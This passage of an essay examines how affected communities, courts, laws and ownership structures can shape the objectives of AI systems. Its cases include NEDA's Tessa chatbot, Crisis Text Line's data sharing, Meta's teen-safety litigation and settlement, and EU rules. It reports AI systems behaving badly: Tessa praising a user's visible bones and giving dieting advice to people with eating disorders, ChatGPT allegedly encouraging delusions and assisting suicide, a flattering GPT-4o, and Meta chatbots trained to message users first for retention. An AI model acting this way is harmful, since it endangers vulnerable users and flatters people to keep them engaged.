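The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a staffed helpline for more than 20 years. Its chatbot, Tessa, was much narrower in scope at first. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers adapted it from their existing online course, which improved people's attitudes to their bodies. The course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much to reach large numbers of people. The researchers therefore rewrote it as an introduction and eight scripted conversations, which ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

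The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The trial's screening survey excluded women who seemed to have a disorder already and gave them information on how to find treatment and reach NEDA's helpline.

Over six months the team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of the chatbot Tessa. One user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another said she had felt best about her body when she could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. The researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours in total, so it was a quick way to catch dangerous replies. The review gave users some influence over the wording, though nobody had asked them what the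 chatbot should be for.

*Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper by a different team, reports that the course reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the trial had involved 700 women and that the chatbot, Tessa, had been on the charity's website since February 2022 (*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, Becker's Behavioral Health).

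That year Cass upgraded its system. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), a US public radio report, the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, which could write replies that no researcher had seen. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and the charity would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades and nobody at NEDA asked what they contained.

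Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that even the original chatbot was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. But the algorithm only helped to choose among replies that people had written, so it could not have invented diet advice. Their more relevant point is that nobody can assume a trial's results still hold after a software upgrade. NEDA had evidence for the original chatbot but was offering the public an upgraded version.

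### Closing the helpline

In March 2023 the helpline's paid staff voted 4–0 to join a union, according to the US labour relations board (NLRB, 2023). Harper (2023), one of the four, writes in *A Union Busting Chatbot?* that four days after the board certified the result, NEDA told them it was letting them go and replacing them with a chatbot. Their union filed charges of retaliation. NEDA's vice-president, Lauren Smolar, gave Fortune (2023) other reasons: calls were increasing, a largely volunteer staff created legal liability, and some people waited a week or more for information. These were real problems, whatever part the union vote played. Thompson later said the decisions on the helpline and on Tessa were separate, but her email to volunteers had announced a "pivot" to Tessa.

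Closing the helpline probably also changed who used the chatbot. Helpline callers included people who were already ill, whom the trial had screened out. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, received similar advice.

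The problem with this advice was easy to miss, partly because many dieters would find nothing odd in it. Tessa's answers might well have passed a test of whether they suited an average member of the public. But for someone with an eating disorder, Maxwell explained, a focus on weight loss makes the illness worse. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots, and both NEDA and Cass apologised. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and outsiders cannot tell how many received such advice.

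An earlier warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to swap crisps for "healthy" snacks such as fruit. Cass said this came from the original script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, denied that the team wrote it. Rauws also described a later incident with the generative feature, but Thompson said she could not identify the incident. Each time, somebody fixed the reported answer and left the chatbot running.

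The helpline staff would have been obvious people to consult. Harper writes that they could think of many ways technology could help their work, so they were not against it in principle. Instead, they learned of the plan when they lost their jobs. NEDA did not bring them back after Tessa failed, and it offered no help by phone or online chat, according to Meisenzahl. It still had a screening tool and a list of resources.

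### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, many of them in severe distress. *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that it had exchanged 219 million messages since 2013. Crisis Text Line created Loris, a company that sells software to make customer service more empathetic, and gave it access to anonymised data from the conversations.

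The charity hoped that Loris would help pay for the crisis service. In an old post on its website, which Truth or Fiction quotes, the charity described itself as Loris's majority shareholder and asked, "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?" This reasoning has some merit, since the service needs money and lessons about calming a distressed person could make other conversations kinder.

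The consent was weak, however. The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit* reports that people who texted the line received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure. Few people would read 50 paragraphs during a suicidal crisis. Even someone who read it carefully might not expect their conversation to help a company sell software for handling complaints.

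Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed all identifying details, and cited earlier praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC answered that the charity had taken the praise out of context, since it concerned sharing data with academic researchers (The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022)). In its own statement, EPIC objected to the purpose of the sharing, arguing that commercial use of such messages is unethical however thoroughly they are anonymised.

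Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement, writing "We hear you" in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022). danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share texters' data, and that no data had been shared since an earlier change of leadership. Trujillo (2025), writing for the charity, adds that it required Loris to return or delete the data and never made money from sharing it.

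This dispute was more about how data was used than about what any system optimised for. Nobody showed that the crisis service had changed its counselling to suit Loris. But the texters' data had gone into a commercial product whose objective had nothing to do with them, and nobody had asked them separately about it. Public anger cut off the supply of data in three days, which the consent form could not do, but it left Loris's objective unchanged.

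### Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to local iwi (tribes). It had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted to transcribe them for people learning the language, but too few fluent speakers had time to do the work. Karen Hao reports in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) that the broadcaster ran a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. In ten days it collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech, enough to train a first speech-recognition model with 86% accuracy.

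The model's objective was to transcribe Māori accurately, which is technically ordinary. Unusually, the broadcaster, Te Hiku Media, had chosen this objective for its own archive before any outside company was involved. It also kept control of the recordings. When Lionbridge, an American company, offered to pay for Māori speech data, Te Hiku Media refused, and its licence requires that any use of the data benefit Māori people. Individual speakers could decline to record, but the broadcaster made the later decisions on their behalf.

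The New Zealand government paid for much of the later work through a research grant. Subscriptions would probably not have covered the cost, because a language with relatively few speakers offers a small market. The licence also has limits, since a broadcaster can withhold its own archive but cannot stop a company from training on audio from the open web. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, learned some Māori that way.

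### Recording the killings of women

In many countries, activists keep their own records of feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender, since official figures are often poor or missing. They find cases by reading many news reports, which is slow and distressing. For *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), Suresh, Movva and colleagues worked with activists to build models that pick out the relevant articles.

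The activists helped define the problem, label the articles and judge the results. To label the articles, the group had to discuss which deaths count as feminicide. The researchers collected more examples where the models did badly. Some models were for activists who record the deaths of particular groups, such as Indigenous women or Black women killed by police.

Suresh and colleagues built models around groups that record particular kinds of deaths, which affected what the models optimised for. They judged the models by whether the articles were relevant to each group. If 50 of 1,000 relevant articles are about Indigenous women, a model that misses all 50 can still find 95% of the total, but it is useless to a group that records only Indigenous women's deaths.

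The researchers did this as academic work, so the tools did not have to earn revenue. The activists did not control everything, since the researchers built the software, but they already had their own databases and methods and could go back to searching by hand if the tools were no good. The tools rely on news reports, so they cannot find a killing that no newspaper reported. Each new definition of a relevant case also needs its own examples and discussions, which makes the approach hard to spread.

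### What separates the cases

| Project | Whom the organisers asked, and when | Could those people refuse? | What changed in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | A council for welfare recipients, about two years in | No, they could only advise | Nothing, though some inputs changed |
| Tessa | Nobody directly, though researchers read users' comments during testing | Only by not using it | The vendor widened a fixed course into open-ended answers |
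| Loris | Texters, through a long disclosure | They had no separate choice about Loris | Nothing, but it lost the data |
| Māori speech recognition | Speakers, from the start | Yes | The community's broadcaster set it |
| Feminicide tools | Activists, from the start | Yes, they could do without the tool | It followed each group's own definition |

A city and two charities ran into trouble without shareholders pressing them for profit, so these cases do not divide simply into companies and everyone else. All three still had budgets to worry about, though, and both charities were working with a company. The last two projects started from work the community was already doing, and the people involved could stop using the software and carry on with that work, whereas welfare applicants could avoid Smart Check only by giving up their claim.

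The two successful projects also had an easier problem, because neither had to settle a conflict like the one between a driver's pay and a platform's profit. Nobody loses money when a machine transcribes an elder's story correctly, and an activist and a researcher both want the model to find the right article. The projects are good evidence that communities can set an objective and get a working system, but weak evidence about what would happen if the objective cost the system's owner money.

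A project in Pittsburgh faced a commercial opponent, a factory whose neighbors could not get officials to act on its pollution. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University heard about the problem at community meetings and worked with residents to build a system that combined residents' reports of smells, video of the smokestacks, and air and wind data. The federal environmental regulator agreed to review the factory's compliance, and within a year the parent company announced that the factory would close, according to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2024). The system may not have been the only reason for the closure. The residents had no say over the factory's objectives and used their data to get a regulator involved.

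The essay calls such collaborations unusual. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) assembled 37 participatory AI projects in *RelAItionship Building*, choosing them to cover as wide a range of methods as possible. Researchers usually recruited the participants, most often the system's users or people who labelled its data. Participants had led or helped to conceive only some of the projects. Some projects left out the people the system would make decisions about because they were hard to reach, much as the Pittsburgh food charity's project had left out the people who would eat the food.

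## Laws, courts and ownership that bind the objective

The Pittsburgh residents had no say over the factory's objectives, so they took their evidence to a regulator. People affected by an AI system can also try to change its objective from outside the company. They can sue, so that harm costs the company money, or press for laws and settlements that limit what the system may do. Some workers have a legal right to information and consultation. A more drastic option is to change the company's ownership or the commitments in its charter.

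### Making harm a cost

A company that maximises profit has little reason to avoid a harm that other people pay for. Liability moves some of the cost back to the company. Suppose a feature of a social media app earns $10 a year per teenage user, and each year it harms one user in a thousand badly enough for a court to award $50,000. The harm comes to $50 per user, five times what the feature earns. But a profit-maximising company will keep the feature as long as

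*r* > *h* × *s* × *D*,

where *r* is the revenue per user, *h* is the chance of harm, *s* is the share of victims who win in court and *D* is the award. If one victim in ten wins, the company expects to pay $5 per user and keeps the feature. It drops the feature only when more than one in five wins.

For years *s* was close to zero for American social media, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from suits over what their users post. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) explains that lawyers got around this protection by suing over the platforms' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations.

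This worked in two trials in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young woman, and awarded $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta expected to take in $90 billion in the first half of 2025, or $6 million roughly every 17 minutes. But many individuals and school districts have claims pending, and a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion.

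The other jury, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Because the penalty was for misleading people, a company could avoid another one by publishing honest warnings, without changing its ranking.

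A second phase, before a judge without a jury, dealt with the design. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim for harm to a whole community, and the judge agreed in August. The evidence he considered on the ranking objective included an internal presentation from 2023, which said that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". Social media algorithm expert Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals or well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over the long run. The court found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that its algorithms did not have to work this way.

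The evidence on the amount of harm is weaker. One expert estimated that 21% of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for the other factors in a state survey, but the survey could not cover every cause of unhappiness in teenagers. The estimate also covers all social media, and the court accepted that Meta shares responsibility with companies such as Snapchat and TikTok.

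The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, restricted Meta's chatbots and required warnings (PBS News, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta has no deadline for these changes and says it will appeal. The judge wrote that he had to reduce the harm without making the platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible", so the ruling protects Meta's business to some extent. Meta's shares fell by only half a percent (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*).

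States have now brought similar suits over chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI may find Section 230 harder to invoke than Meta did, since ChatGPT writes its own answers. But insofar as the states' case rests on what OpenAI told the public, a win could make the company market ChatGPT more carefully without changing the reward signals used to train it.

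Liability also fails when the company can't pay. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 amid claims that its products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides. In December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a legal duty of care. Chatbot companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm to children, test for it and publish the results. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests. It also cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Mandatory testing could catch a goal like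 that before release, whereas a lawsuit can be brought only after someone has been harmed.

### The danger to lawful speech

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article and is no admirer of Meta, thinks both March verdicts should frighten anyone who cares about free speech online. He argues that nobody would get addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. He concludes that the harm comes from the content, which Section 230 was supposed to cover. He quotes Eric Goldman, who regards a platform's choices about how to present posts as a publisher's editorial decisions. Every forum and search engine makes such choices too. If each choice can lead to a trial, small sites may remove lawful posts or close because they cannot afford the lawyers.

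The Los Angeles trial judge had ruled that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". The paint example shows that the design does no harm without content, but this does not refute the ruling, because the content might do much less harm without the design. A missing childproof cap is likewise harmless on a bottle of water but dangerous on a bottle of bleach. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, reordering people's feeds had a small effect on how they felt about their political opponents.

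Still, speech has constitutional protection, unlike bleach. Masnick's objection is weak against a rule on notifications at two in the morning, because a company can hold those back regardless of their content. It is much stronger against a rule on ranking, which determines whose posts people see. This makes the objective harder to change by law, because ranking is where the company pursues it most directly.

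### Limits on teenagers' time

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, where the documents on its time-spent goals came out. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. Jackson (2026) puts that sum at about three months' profit in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

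The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms and describes them as subject to court approval. The court entered the judgment the same day, so the deadlines run from 27 August (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

| Term for users under 18 | Does it change what the feed maximises? |
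|---|---|
| Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit | No |
| No access from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block | No |
| Notifications off by default from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | No |
| No counts of likes or reactions | No |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | No |
| The option of a feed without personalisation | Only for those who choose it |

Meta also has to maintain and improve its existing safety measures for teenagers' content, which may keep some posts out of their feeds. But nothing on California's list stops the normal feed from ranking the remaining posts by predicted engagement. The closest measure is the optional chronological feed, which has the drawbacks that Facebook found in its 2020 test. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that the option was a missed opportunity, because few people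 change their default settings and it covers only the home feed. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people that their recommendations draw on.

The time limit can still influence the objective indirectly. Suppose Meta tests two changes on fifty teenagers, ten of whom already spend two hours a day on Instagram. The first makes the feed more compulsive and would add 30 minutes a day for each of those ten. The second would add 5 minutes a day for each of the other forty, who are well under the limit. Without a limit, the first change would add more time in total, 300 minutes to 200. With the limit, the first would add nothing, so the second would score higher. Meta would still be measuring time spent, but it would no longer gain from keeping the heaviest users scrolling.

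These users most need a limit. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, so a two-hour limit would cut their use by more than half. The two-hour limit, although parents can lift it, is also stricter than New Mexico's own limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. It would not affect a teenager who spends 46 minutes a day on Instagram, Meta's milestone for 2026, and Meta would have the same reason as before to try to increase that time.

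Teenagers who reach the limit can also open another app. In 2024, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. Meta (2026) said the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. To encourage this, the settlement makes about $5 billion of Meta's payment depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent rules and comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block starts at 10pm. Meta would then pay more, but its rivals would lose the advantage of having no limits.

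An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and documents and can report concerns to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audits confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

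The Young People's Alliance welcomed the changes and said it had been demanding them for years, but they may harm others. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears that Meta will collect more data on everyone to check ages, and that a duty to restrict sexual content could block information on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. A law imposing such a duty would face a constitutional challenge. But Meta agreed to these terms voluntarily, so it is unclear, she told Jackson, whether the users they affect can contest them at all.

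### Addictive design in the EU

European law gives a regulator more direct power over ranking. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose, including those to children and to mental well-being. They must reduce those risks, if necessary by adapting their recommenders. They must also offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

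In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to add effective breaks and change the recommender. That goes further than anything on California's list. But a preliminary finding is only a formal accusation, which TikTok rejected and may answer before the Commission decides. A final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

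The penalty is large enough to affect a company's decision about any feature, and nobody has to win a lawsuit first. But the law does not set a new objective to replace engagement, so a company could meet its duty by adding a guardrail metric for, say, use after midnight, and still maximise engagement within that limit.

### Rights to be told and consulted

Uber's drivers in the UK had to request their own data to learn even roughly how their pay had changed. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which does not apply in the UK, would give them a better starting point. It sets out several duties for companies that organise work through an app:

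1. The company must tell workers and their representatives which decisions its automated systems make or support, the main parameters they use and the relative importance of each.
2. It must inform and consult the representatives before it introduces such a system or changes its use substantially.
3. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice. If the company has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays, provided the cost is proportionate.
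4. At least every two years the company must evaluate, with the representatives, how the systems' decisions affect working conditions.

The second and third of these duties resemble what Norwegian metalworkers won in the 1970s. Suppose a delivery company plans to offer lower fees to couriers who have accepted low fees before. The couriers' representatives would learn of this parameter in advance, and their expert could estimate how much money the couriers would lose. Binns and colleagues could not tell from the outside whether Uber set pay in any such way.

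The company can still go ahead if the talks end without agreement. Only workers whom the law treats as employees have the full right to consultation. The directive makes that status easier to establish, but people who remain self-employed mainly get rights to information and to human review of important decisions.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of what it changes. A directive generally creates no duties for a private company until national law does, so a courier in a country that is late can't enforce these rights against the platform.

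The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it does not add a right to negotiate over what the system should achieve. Public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score people's credit, must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights and identify the groups likely to be affected. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups where appropriate, and its articles encourage voluntary codes that promote participation in design. A bank could therefore complete the required assessment without consulting any borrowers.

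### Cooperatives and public-benefit companies

A platform's objective depends on who owns it. In the earlier example of a £20 fare, the software moved money from the driver to the platform because the platform's owners kept the profit. If the drivers own the platform, the profit is theirs, so moving £5 from pay to profit only delays when they receive it. The Drivers Cooperative, which launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021, said it would take 15% of each fare, compared with the 25% that Uber used to take in the UK.

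There is good evidence from older industries that cooperatives pursue different goals from capitalist firms. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared the two kinds of company in Italy between 1982 and 1994. Wages in the cooperatives were 14% lower on average and varied more, while employment varied less. This fits a company whose members would rather share a pay cut in a bad year than lay each other off. Worker ownership therefore doesn't guarantee higher pay, although some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who join cooperatives and those who don't.

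None of this is direct evidence about AI systems. Ride-hailing cooperatives are particularly hard to start because passengers want a car within minutes and a new app has few drivers. Investors could cover the early losses, but they would normally want some control in return. A cooperative also doesn't represent everyone it affects. Drivers who own the platform have a reason to raise fares, passengers who own it have a reason to cut drivers' pay, and neither group has much reason to consider how traffic affects residents. Te Hiku Media avoided this conflict because the tribes that own it wanted the same thing from its software as the users did.

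In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, the directors of a public-benefit company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If a chatbot harms a child, the family can sue over the harm, but not over how the directors balanced these interests.

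Anthropic is a public-benefit company, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Before that, a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity controlled OpenAI. The company launched the flattering version of GPT-4o under that structure, and set its "Code Orange" goal for daily users in the month of the conversion. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy three years before that launch. Its legal form may be part of the reason, but the test may equally reflect the interests of the researchers who founded the company. Two companies are too few to show whether legal form affects a company's objectives, but they do show that a company with a public mission in its charter can still use a commercial metric when deciding what to release.

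Many US states have a related kind of law, which allows directors to consider employees and communities when selling a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such laws. It found that directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for themselves, but secured very little for anyone else. Delaware's public-benefit law requires directors to consider other people, rather than only permitting it, but under both kinds of law the shareholders are still the ones who can remove directors.

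German companies offer a middle course, in which workers elect some members of the supervisory board. A reform exempted stock corporations founded after August 1994 from having to give workers a third of the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and after that date. The seats had no measurable effect on wages and did not deter investment. If anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital. A minority of seats probably gives workers more information than control. On an AI company's board, it might at least let someone ask why a launch rule protects daily use but not sleep.

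### Who is entitled to decide?

Milton Friedman would have objected to most of this. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Executives work for the owners of the company, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom.
2. An executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending other people's money: the shareholders', the customers' or the employees'.
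3. In effect the executive is taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, and nobody elected him to do either.
4. Owners who care about the purpose can pay for it themselves, and citizens can vote for laws.

Friedman's argument is better than its reputation. Few people would want Mark Zuckerberg to decide what is good for teenagers and fund it by reducing what everyone else gets. Friedman also expected companies to obey the law and avoid deception, so he could consistently have accepted both the New Mexico penalty for misleading children and a law limiting their time online.

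Hart and Zingales (2017) dispute the fourth step in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. If a company doesn't donate to a cause, its owners can donate their own money instead, but they often can't undo a harm that is inseparable from how the company earns its profit. If a feed keeps a child awake until 3 a.m., a shareholder who objects can't use her dividend to restore the child's lost sleep. The company could have prevented the harm far more cheaply. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should ask shareholders what they want, though this still gives no vote to affected people who own no shares, such as the child.

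Stakeholder theory goes further. In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*, Freeman (1984) argued that managers should take into account all of a company's stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect its objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them. Jensen (2001) objected in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that nobody can maximise several things at once, and that managers who answer to everyone can't be held accountable because they can justify almost any decision.

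The first half of Jensen's objection has little force against AI companies, because their ranking formulas and release rules already weigh many aims against each other. The second half is more serious. Somebody has to set the weights, and a manager who sets them on behalf of drivers or patients without asking them has only gained discretion. This is a reason to give the affected people some power of their own, as the Norwegian unions had, rather than rely on a manager's good intentions.

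But being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but they don't get a vote. By the same reasoning, a rival whose sales fall because ChatGPT improves has no claim to decide how OpenAI trains it. People who can easily use another product perhaps have only the claims everybody has, to honest information and protection from harm.

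The suitors, however, can go elsewhere. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam had no real alternative to Smart Check, and a tenant may find that most large landlords nearby use the same pricing software. A driver who depends on one app for a living works under rules that the company can change overnight. These people have a much stronger case for a share in the decision, because the system governs part of their lives and they have no practical way to avoid it.

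Even a minimal right not to be harmed requires someone to define harm. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o would disagree with Adam Raine's parents about what counts as harm, and Amsterdam's officials would disagree with the welfare recipients who advised them. A court or legislature can decide such disputes without giving either side a veto, but not fairly if it has heard only from the company.
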